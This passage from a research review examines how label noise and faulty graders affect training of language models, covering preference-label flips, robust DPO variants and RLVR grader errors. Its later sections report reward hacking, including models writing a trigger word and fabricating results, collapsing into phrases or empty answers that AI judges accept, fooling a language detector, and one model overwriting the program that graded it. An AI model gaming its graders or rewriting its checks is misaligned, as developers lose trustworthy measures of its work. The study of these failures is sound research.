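| $1,025 | 30% | 4% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose divide budgets into three regimes. On the smallest budgets, the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind to finish teaching the model the task, so ten weak labels help more than one careful label. On medium budgets, the developer can buy enough weak labels to teach the model nearly all they can, and the rest of the money is better spent on careful ones. On large budgets, careful labels alone are enough, and money spent on weak ones is wasted. The boundaries are approximate. In a related average over five tasks, spending the whole budget on careful labels was already the best choice at $1,024.

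In Lin and colleagues' simulations, cheap single labels were the better choice at larger budgets, while here careful labels were. The type of error probably explains the difference. Lin and colleagues' workers made random errors, but a small language model makes systematic ones, so at some point adding more of its labels stops helping. In another test, on the exam-question benchmark MMLU, the weak labels were 70.2% accurate. If their errors had been random, ten weak labels would have been worth 1.6 careful ones by the price rule, and weak labels would have been the better purchase at any budget.

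Mallen and Belrose also compared models of different sizes on MMLU. With 256 or 1,024 careful labels, Llama-3 8B didn't reliably learn to give the right answers, but the much larger Llama-3 70B mostly did. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's training service, so they never found a budget at which weak labels helped it. They think that a large model has already learned most of the answers in pretraining and that further training mainly establishes which question it should answer, which takes few examples, but they should be right. OpenAI's earlier training may also have prepared GPT-4o-mini for this kind of test, so size may not be the whole explanation.

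Small changes in method sometimes raised accuracy as much as extra money did. At the $65 budget, putting two weakly labeled examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. At $257, using the careful labels on the questions the model was least sure about after the weak stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79%.

These experiments used models from 2024. If the pattern continues, today's stronger models would need very few careful labels for tasks they already understand, and weak labels would rarely be worth buying for those tasks.

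### Tasks without known answers

Nearly all of these studies scored a trained model against known answers, and most also used those answers to create the cheap labels. Developers rely most on cheap feedback for tasks without known answers, such as writing a long research report or making a large change to a program. On such tasks, the careful labels may be wrong too, and the model may not already be able to tell good work from bad. Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how closely their tests resemble work that challenges human experts.

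The simulated workers may also make errors in cheap labels look easier to correct than they are. Apart from the MS-COCO workers and the annotators in Liao and colleagues' records, nearly all the annotators in these studies were programs that made errors at a fixed rate, so each additional label had an independent chance of being right. When hurried people compare two long responses, a second person may simply choose the longer one, as the first did.

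Finally, these models only choose among fixed answers. A classifier that is wrong about one unusual kind of item loses accuracy only on that kind, so a few such errors barely change its overall accuracy. The same errors could do much more harm in a reward model, because the language model trains on the reward model's scores.

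## Experiments that flip preference labels on purpose

To measure how much wrong labels harm a language model, researchers take a set of preference pairs, swap "chosen" and "rejected" on a known share of them, and train on the result. Most compare the resulting model with one trained on the original labels. Those labels already contain mistakes, so the total error rate is higher than the flip rate. If 15% of labels were wrong originally, flipping a random 20% would make 29% wrong.

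### Two results from 2024

Two early experiments seem to disagree about how much label noise matters. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, report that adding 10 percentage points of noise can cut a trained model's win rate by 30 points.

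With 30% of labels flipped, Shen and colleagues' reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, so "unaffected" is too strong a word for the first result. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a small drop can be a large part of what a model has learned. For example, a model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

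Gao and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as their gold standard. A smaller language model wrote pairs of responses, the gold model picked the winners, and the researchers corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels. They then trained the smaller model on those labels with DPO and had the gold model compare the smaller model's answers from before and after training. A win rate above 50% for the trained model means that training helped.

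Up to 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The drops of 20 to 30 points occurred only above 40% noise. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50% the trained model won fewer than half the comparisons, so the feedback made it worse.

Both experiments found a slow decline followed by a steep one. The rule for how much more data is needed to offset wrong labels predicts this shape when the errors are random. Going from 10% to 20% wrong labels multiplies the data needed by 1.8, going from 40% to 45% multiplies it by four, and at 50% no amount of data is enough.

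### Swaps that annotators don't notice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, first tested whether annotators would notice if their answers were changed. Fifty workers from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, each judged 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of their choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only one response. This was usually the response they had selected, but four times per person it was the one they had rejected.

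The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of their swaps. One worker had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% is not an error rate, because in ordinary labeling nobody swaps the answers and the software would have recorded the worker's original click. Wu also had AI models sort the explanations by content, and 34.5% of them described the response the person had originally chosen. Those people seem to have remembered their choice without objecting to the swap. Another 21% described the substituted response, and most of the rest were too vague to classify. The study still suggests that many people hold these preferences only weakly, and that asking annotators to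 explain their labels may catch few mistakes.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. After each judge picked a response and gave its reasons, Wu matter-of-factly told it that it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the switch at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

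The judges could reread their first answer, which made the swap easy to catch. When that answer gave a choice without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the swap significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Nearly all the judges gave in to open pressure. When the user said that the other response was much better, the median rate of giving in was 91% among the thirteen judges with usable results. Developers who collect AI labels usually record the first answer and don't argue with it, so this weakness would matter mainly where judges review or revise labels.

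### What flipped labels did to two reward models

Wu then flipped 10% to 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion. The reward margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. On test pairs with their original labels, the average margin fell by half with an estimated 16.3% of training labels flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

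Accuracy fell much more slowly. These are DeBERTa's results, where the last column treats the 17.4 points lost at 50% flips as everything the model had learned:

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

Random flips narrow the gap between two responses' scores without reversing it, as calculated earlier, and accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on reward models trained on graded ratings, found a similar pattern after replacing labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% with a quarter replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. Some random replacements are right by chance, so replacing half the labels does less damage than flipping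 half.

Accuracy can also change little when many individual decisions change. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa disagreed with its clean-label version on 11% of test pairs, but it corrected about as many mistakes as it introduced. Two models trained on the same labels would also disagree on some pairs, so the flips probably don't account for all 11%. A statistical test that compared the two versions pair by pair detected 20% corruption every time and 10% corruption 64% of the time. A developer who has only the corrupted labels can't run this test, because it requires a model trained on clean ones.

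To see how the flips would affect actual answers, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. For each prompt, each reward model picked the response it scored highest, and the clean-label reward model graded the picks. The clean-label model's own picks scored 0.335 points higher than random ones, but this overstates its advantage because it was in effect grading itself. Picks by the model trained with half the labels flipped were no better than random.

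That model's own top score still rose as it had more responses to choose from, which Wu calls an illusion of optimization. Even random scores would produce this rise, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight. A rising reward therefore doesn't show that the answers are improving.

With 50% of the labels flipped, selecting responses with the reward model was no better or worse than picking at random, which is what a developer would do without one. The feedback was therefore useless but not harmful. Selecting responses this way is a milder test than reinforcement learning, which can move a model toward unusual responses that the reward model scores too highly.

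The 50% model's scores also had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length. Wu interprets this as growing reliance on surface features and contrasts it with 0.16 for the clean-label model, but the 0.16 is an ordinary correlation. The ordinary correlation rose to 0.29 at 30% flips and fell to 0.15 at 50%. Half-flipped labels contain no preference for length, so the 50% model's pattern must come from somewhere else, perhaps from how the model processed long text before this training.

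### Close pairs and clear pairs

In another test, Wu flipped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins (the close pairs) or the 30% with the largest (the clear pairs). Flipping the clear pairs preserved most of the signal, while flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed it in both reward models. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from its clean-label version after the close flips and 23% after the clear ones. Flipping half of all labels at random changed the ranking on 44%.

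Wu briefly attributes this to close pairs providing a disproportionate share of the learning signal. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how that could happen. If the reward model already scores the better response 2 points higher, one more correct label produces a correction of only 0.12, compared with 0.5 when the scores are equal. Clear pairs therefore contribute less as training goes on, and most of what remains to be learned comes from close pairs. Flipping the labels on all the close pairs pushes this later learning in the wrong direction.

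But the same formula gives a flipped label on a clear pair a correction of 0.88, which suggests that clear flips should do more harm. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, show for a simplified version of DPO that a flip has more effect on training when the two responses have more different features. (Very different responses can still be equally good, so this isn't quite the same as a clear pair.)

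The experiments also conflict. Gao and colleagues found that noise concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as the same amount of uniform noise. In the best-of-many test by Aouad and colleagues, the quality of the selected responses still followed the predicted curve when noise of this kind changed a third of the labels.

The results may conflict because the experiments were designed differently. The simulated annotators in those two experiments were almost guessing on close pairs, so about half of the labels on the closest pairs were still right. Wu made every label on the close pairs wrong, and a reward model can learn from such systematic errors to score the slightly worse response higher.

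When real annotators can't tell two responses apart, they probably guess, unless they fall back on a habit such as choosing the longer one. Wu's result is therefore a good reason to worry about annotators who settle close comparisons by habit, but it probably overstates the damage from guessing.

### Accuracy, margins and written answers

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from measuring different things. Shen and colleagues measured accuracy, but they also found that more flips pushed their reward models' predicted probabilities toward 50%. Wu measured this same shrinkage as a falling margin. A reward model's accuracy can therefore be robust to flipped labels even when its margin is cut in half.

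A developer can partly compensate for a smaller margin by lowering β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a smaller margin is not necessarily a serious problem. The harm is greater when margins shrink unevenly or the scores contain other errors.

Neither measure shows how good the trained model's own answers are. In the flipping experiments by Xu and colleagues, accuracy did not track win rate. On HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 rewrote the chosen responses, plain DPO with 10% of labels flipped made the model's answers worse, as described earlier, while its accuracy stayed above 93%. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the model's accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing, yet its answers beat the starting model's 64% of the time.

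Accuracy measures whether a model can rank two answers it didn't write, which may be too easy on HH_Golden. Xu and colleagues note that the dataset's chosen and rejected responses come from distinct distributions, so a model might tell them apart by style without learning to write good answers.

### When the model was better off untrained

Most of these experiments compare training on flipped labels with training on the original ones, which shows how much the flips hurt but not whether the feedback was still worth using. A few also compare both with the model before training. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with SimPO, a relative of DPO, and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares its answers with a reference model's. The model scored 17.1 before training, 32.1 after training on the original labels, and 25.1 after training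 with 20% of the labels flipped at random. The flips removed almost half of the improvement, but training was still clearly better than not training.

The flips in Xu and colleagues' experiments did more damage because they followed features of the responses. Besides finding the collapse on HH_Golden, the researchers tested two larger models on UltraFeedback. With 20% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO had a 63% win rate against its starting version, while Mistral-7B had only 46%. With 40% flipped, the win rates were 56% and 35%. The same kind of feedback therefore improved Llama and made Mistral worse. The researchers did not report results for these two models without added flips, so the flips may not be the only reason for Mistral's decline.

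Gao and colleagues come closest to a leave-out comparison. They removed the pairs whose responses had similar gold scores and trained on the rest. When the errors fell mainly on these close pairs, filtering consistently improved the win rate, even though it discarded more than half of the data. It did not help against uniform random errors, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. The filter also relied on the gold reward model, which a real developer would not have.

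None of these experiments compares cheap and careful labels at the same budget. They show how much accuracy matters when the number of labels is fixed, but a developer choosing between the two kinds also has to consider how many of each they could afford.

### What noise-robust losses recover

Several research groups have changed the training loss so that wrong labels do less harm. Conservative DPO and robust DPO, a correction by Chowdhury and colleagues, treat every label alike. Robust DPO divides by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this divisor reaches zero at a flip rate of 50%, where the labels contain no information. ROPO instead gives each pair its own weight and can discard pairs that look wrong.

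Xu and colleagues compared these with their own flipping-aware method, which estimates a flip rate for each pair from features such as length. The table shows how often Pythia-1B's answers on HH_Golden beat those it gave before preference training:

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87% | 34% | 30% | 21% | 27% |
| Conservative DPO | 88% | 57% | 62% | 38% | 49% |
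| Robust DPO | 77% | 83% | 54% | 58% | 54% |
| ROPO | 71% | 81% | 54% | 54% | 49% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 89% | 89% | 83% | 88% | 79% |

Every robust method did better than plain DPO once labels were flipped, and robust DPO never fell below 50%. The flipping-aware method recovered nearly all of the loss at most of the flip rates. As noted earlier, the test favored this method, although the researchers put it at a disadvantage by letting it use only length. The uneven results of the other methods suggest that differences of a few points mean little.

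Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with some of the labels flipped at random. They compared its answers with those of the same model trained by plain DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% in this comparison means the method made up for all the flips.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
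|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovered part of the lost performance, while conservative DPO reduced performance further. This fits the earlier calculation, in which conservative DPO shrinks margins that flips have already narrowed. Gao and colleagues also found that raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point, did not help against noise.

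The last two methods in the table are designed to assess each pair separately. Luo and colleagues' own method, reliability-weighted DPO, gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the preferences of the model being trained, and can reverse them. PLC-DPO treats each pair as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied. Even when trained with 30% of labels flipped, both methods beat DPO trained on the original labels.

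However, PLC-DPO and reliability-weighted DPO can't have beaten DPO mainly by finding the flipped labels. With 20% of labels flipped, only 20% of PLC-DPO's correction went to flipped pairs, no more than if it had chosen pairs at random. Reliability-weighted DPO targeted flipped labels better, but it flagged only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the other labels. The two methods did about equally well, and both also beat DPO with no added flips. They may be better ways to train on UltraFeedback in general, perhaps because its original labels also contain mistakes.

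Cho and colleagues' method raises the same doubt. It makes small changes to the model and gives less weight to pairs whose margins collapse. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 35.7 with the original labels and 27.8 with 20% random flips, while SimPO scored 32.1 and 25.1. It started ahead and lost slightly more to the flips, though it lost slightly less on win rates without the length adjustment. The researchers also tested Dr. DPO, an earlier method designed for noisy labels, and found that it did worse than plain DPO when length-related flips affected at least 20% of labels.

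There is also a limit to how well any method can find flipped labels. Luo and colleagues consider someone who knows the true gap between two responses and must decide from one label whether it was flipped, when both possibilities are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

1 / (1 + e^gap)

With a gap of 2.2 points, this is 10%, but with a gap of 0.4 it is 40%, which is only slightly better than guessing. A loss function can therefore catch some mistakes on clear pairs, but a developer needs more information to find mistakes on close pairs, such as a second label or a record of the annotator's other mistakes.

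## Reinforcement learning from a grader that makes mistakes

The experiments with flipped preference pairs used labels that stayed fixed during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model keeps writing new responses, and a grader, such as an answer checker, a set of tests or an AI judge, accepts or rejects each one. The grader can reward a bad response (a false acceptance) or give a good response no reward (a false rejection). If these errors are random, the balance between them determines whether training makes the model better or worse. Systematic errors can do far more damage, because the model can learn to write the bad responses that the grader accepts.

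### Why the direction of learning depends on J

The RLVR method described earlier is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

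Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does when the grader makes random errors. Suppose the grader accepts good responses at rate a and bad ones at rate b, so that Youden's index, J, is a − b. If it accepts a share q of all responses, the average reward is q and the standard deviation σ is √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the average advantages are

good responses: (a − q) / σ

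bad responses: (b − q) / σ

Subtracting the second from the first removes q and leaves

advantage gap = (a − b) / σ = J / σ

The standard deviation is always positive, so the gap has the same sign as J. If J is positive, good responses have the higher average advantage and become more common. If J is negative, bad responses become more common. If J is zero, neither kind becomes more common on average.

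The speed of learning also depends on how often the model already succeeds. In Rad and colleagues' simplified model, which treats all good responses as one option and all bad ones as another, an update changes the log-odds of a good response in proportion to

g(1 − g) × J / σ

where g is the share of responses that are good. The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 when half the responses are good and about 0.01 when 1% are. It is zero when none are, so even a perfect grader can't teach the model to solve a problem that it never gets right.

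### A 65% accurate grader that makes the model worse

Suppose a model writes 100 responses, 10 good and 90 bad, and the grader accepts 2 of the good ones and 27 of the bad ones. It judges 2 good and 63 bad responses correctly, so its accuracy is 65%. But it accepts 20% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, so J is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.45, so the average advantage of good responses is 0.22 lower than that of bad ones, and training makes the model worse.

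A less accurate grader could be much more useful. One that accepts 9 of the 10 good responses and 45 of the 90 bad ones is only 54% accurate, but its J is 0.4.

When a grader's errors are random and its J is zero, training with it is no better or worse than not training. This can happen at different accuracies. If 10% of responses are good, a grader with a J of zero can have any accuracy from 10% to 90%, depending on how many responses it accepts. Near 90%, it rejects almost everything and is right mainly because most responses are bad.

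To estimate J, a developer needs gold labels for enough good and bad responses. If the developer has 100 of each, and the grader accepts 80% of the good responses and 30% of the bad ones, the estimate of J is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.06. If only one response in ten is good, the developer has to check about 1,000 responses to find 100 good ones.

### Experiments around the threshold

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 problems with eight responses per group. They ran tests to check whether each program worked, then changed some of the results at random. They trained the model five times at each setting and measured what share of 594 new problems it solved on the first try. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of them.

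| J | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. The limit on response length may also have contributed to this collapse. Rad and colleagues point out that a failing model may write longer responses, and that the training software cut off overlong responses and gave them no reward.

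In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. The difference of 1.4 points is only about eight problems, but the formula for the advantage gap predicts the same order. When 12.8% of programs are good, a grader that makes only false rejections accepts about 4% of all programs, which gives a small standard deviation and a gap of 1.56. A grader that makes only false acceptances accepts 74% of all programs, which gives a larger standard deviation and a gap of 0.68.

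However, the formula assumes large groups. In groups of eight, the first grader often accepts nothing, and the algorithm learns nothing from those groups. Allowing for this, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60 if every problem is equally hard. Rad and colleagues cite a formula for late training, which favors the opposite order. But it describes a model that is nearly always right, and the model here solved at most about a fifth of the problems.

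The title *Rate or Fate?* refers to whether grader errors only slow learning or also change where it ends. The theory predicts that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Under the earlier rule for noisy labels, the same J would require four times as much data, because that rule allows for chance variation that this estimate leaves out. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, which was too early to confirm the prediction about eventual accuracy. By then, the two settings with a J of 0.3 had produced only 23% and 40% of the improvement achieved with a perfect grader.

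These runs also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The theory predicts that, with the penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, at a point that depends on J. A noisier grader would then leave the model less accurate however long training lasted. The penalty would also stop a grader with a negative J from ruining the model completely, though it couldn't make the feedback useful.

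### Flipping the rewards for whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found much greater tolerance for errors. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on math problems with PPO, an algorithm that compares each reward with a second model's prediction instead of a group average. For a random share of questions, they reversed the reward for every response, so wrong answers got 1 and right answers got 0.

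The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Training collapsed when rewards were flipped on 50% of questions.

The flips at 40% give an average J of 0.2, yet the model kept about 95% of the improvement, far more than in Rad and colleagues' runs at a J of 0.3. One likely reason is that Lv and colleagues' model had stopped improving by about step 150, so the noisy runs had time to catch up. Another is that part of the task was easy, since *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured a score of about 42% for the same model before training. Much of the climb from 5% may therefore have come from learning to present answers in the required format.

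If 60% of questions train the model toward right answers and 40% train it away from them, the average update still favors right answers. That is enough to explain why the model learned despite the flips, without assuming, as Lv and colleagues suggest, that wrong answers helped because they often contain useful reasoning.

Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant of grader errors, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell to zero with 30% of questions flipped. The theory predicts slow learning in this case, not collapse, because the average J was still 0.4. But the theory describes the average update, and a weak model gets very few rewards for right answers. If 5% of its answers are right and 30% of questions are flipped, about 89% of rewards go to wrong answers. Chance variation could then easily outweigh the small average push toward right answers.

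The damage also depends on whether the errors affect a whole group or single responses. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping the grades of single responses mostly just slows training. An experiment by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, found otherwise. Flipping the grades in up to 15% of whole groups left the best result within 2 points of clean training, while flipping the grades of 10% of single responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

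The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If all eight responses to a question are right and the grader marks them all wrong, every reward is zero and the algorithm makes no change. If the grader marks only one wrong, that correct response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer open-ended questions, using reward models of different accuracy, and had GPT-4o compare the answers. The model trained with an 85% accurate reward model won 4 percentage points more comparisons than it lost against the model trained with a 75% accurate one, and about 25 points more against the model trained with a 65% accurate one. The less accurate reward models also gave scores closer together, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference. Lv and colleagues did not compare the trained models with the original Qwen-2.5-7B, so the 65% accurate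 reward model may still have been better than none.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Real graders often have a J well above zero. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. An AI verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. In theory, training with either grader should improve a model, but the theory assumes that a grader is equally likely to accept any bad response. Real graders accept some kinds of bad response much more readily than others.

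Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a model can learn which bad responses pass. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding one type of error at a time to a correct grader. Training lasted 500 steps, with four responses to each question. The table shows how often each model's first answer to a new question was right.

| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
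|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct grader | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
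| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered scores by at most 14 points. When the grader rejected a common format, it did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid that format. But when the grader accepted every response containing "python", both models performed worse than before training.

The models learned to write Python code, which they couldn't run, and then made up the result, rather than simply adding the word "python" to good answers. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then usually did the sum correctly. Once nearly every response contained it, the responses all got the same reward and learning stalled.

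A developer would not have foreseen this collapse from J. The "python" grader accepts every right answer, so J equals 1 minus the false acceptance rate and can't fall below zero. At the start, an ordinary attempt at the sum earned a reward only about 20% of the time, while writing "python" earned one every time, so the model had more to gain from the trigger than from better arithmetic.

This also suggests why a less reliable trigger did little harm. When "python" earned a reward for wrong answers only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it, and their accuracy rose almost as it did with the correct grader. A trigger that works half the time earns more reward than ordinary attempts only while the model gets less than about half its sums right. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps.

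Egashira and colleagues then used phrases of three words as triggers, to find out what separates a collapse from a plateau. For each phrase, they calculated the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would get from a correct grader. It is positive if those responses are better than average. These are four of the results:

| Phrase the grader accepted | Share of responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
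|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, but only "reason step by", the more common one, caused a collapse. The model learned to repeat its instructions, which contained that phrase, and never answered the question. "Let me verify" disappeared during training because correct answers without it also earned rewards. Phrases that usually appeared in good answers spread even when they were uncommon at first, and accuracy then leveled off below what training with a correct grader would have reached.

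A grader that is more accurate at the start can do more harm. In one test, researchers had the grader accept nearly correct answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but both models did worse than when the grader accepted errors in both directions. They had probably learned to overestimate or underestimate.

False rejections were surprisingly harmless, even when extremely common. When one grader rejected every response written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo instead learned to repeat English words in a way that fooled the language detector.

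Whether a grader's error ruins training can also depend on the starting model. The researchers repeated the "python" test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote the word during training, so it never triggered the error, and it improved normally.

Occasional correct grading helped, but how much is needed depends on the error. When the grader's errors caused a plateau, using the correct grader for one step in ten mostly restored learning. Preventing the "python" collapse required the correct grader every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

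### Collapses under AI judges

AI judges have triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Zhao and colleagues showing that judges often accept a response containing only a symbol or a stock opening. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. During one training run, 94.26% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

In another experiment in the survey, Li, Wu and Liu trained a model on math problems ten times, using an AI judge to grade its answers. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and the pattern became established within about 170 steps. They then retrained the judge to reject the triggers they had found. This prevented the collapses, but a new search found other triggers that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

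Graders of individual reasoning steps can have the same weakness. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models that earned very high rewards by repeating simple steps that did nothing to solve the problem, while their accuracy fell.

Gupta and Joshi also cite a study that comes close to measuring a break-even accuracy for judges. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The break-even accuracy for that model and task was therefore between 81% and 92%, far above the 50% it would be if errors were random and half the responses were good. This range shouldn't be treated as a general rule, because a judge's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show which of its errors a model will learn to exploit.

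A judge may also become less accurate as the model improves, because better models write more convincing wrong answers. In a study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. At 17%, J can be at most 0.17, even if the verifier accepts every right answer. A developer therefore has to keep checking the judge against gold labels for answers from the latest version of the model.

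### Leaky test suites

Programming tests are leaky when they accept programs that don't work. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of two collections of programming tasks used for training, in which the tests for at least a quarter of the sampled tasks accepted a patch known to be wrong. These errors are systematic, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such tests affect training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from the public MBPP collection. One version of the model earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps. Zhang registered the main analysis before collecting the data, which rules out choosing a favorable comparison afterward.

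The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained on them was hardly any worse on new tasks. The model trained on the larger test set scored 0.20 points higher, and the upper limit of that estimate was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both models improved over the untrained model, so training on the leaky tests was still better than no training. Results were similar for two other small models.

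About half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set were not wrong; the larger set had graded them incorrectly. Zhang checked all 2,821 such programs from the first model and confirmed errors in 47.57% of them, after adjusting for repeated records, so the original tests had still rewarded many broken programs.

These errors seem to have been harmless because the model could learn little from them. A wrong program that passed the tests for one task would be useless on another, unlike the word "python", which earned a reward on every sum. The share of false acceptances didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. In the largest category of error, all 55 wrong programs were different.

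Zhang's claims cover only small models and short training. A stronger model might find a shortcut that works across tasks, as some models have when they could edit the tests. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a model learned to overwrite the program that graded it in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

Sampling programs from the model before training can show which tests need repair. Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Tasks with higher counts tended to have more false acceptances during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false acceptances. In Zhang's experiment, though, better tests mainly made the reward more accurate and did little to improve the model.

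### When random rewards improve a model

Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information about which responses are good. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin flip, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding a common wrong answer raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the required box raised it by 13.8.

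These results don't fit the theory. A coin flip has a J of zero, and rewarding wrong answers gives a negative J, so neither should have helped. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, a grader with a J of zero improved the model by only 0.6 points.

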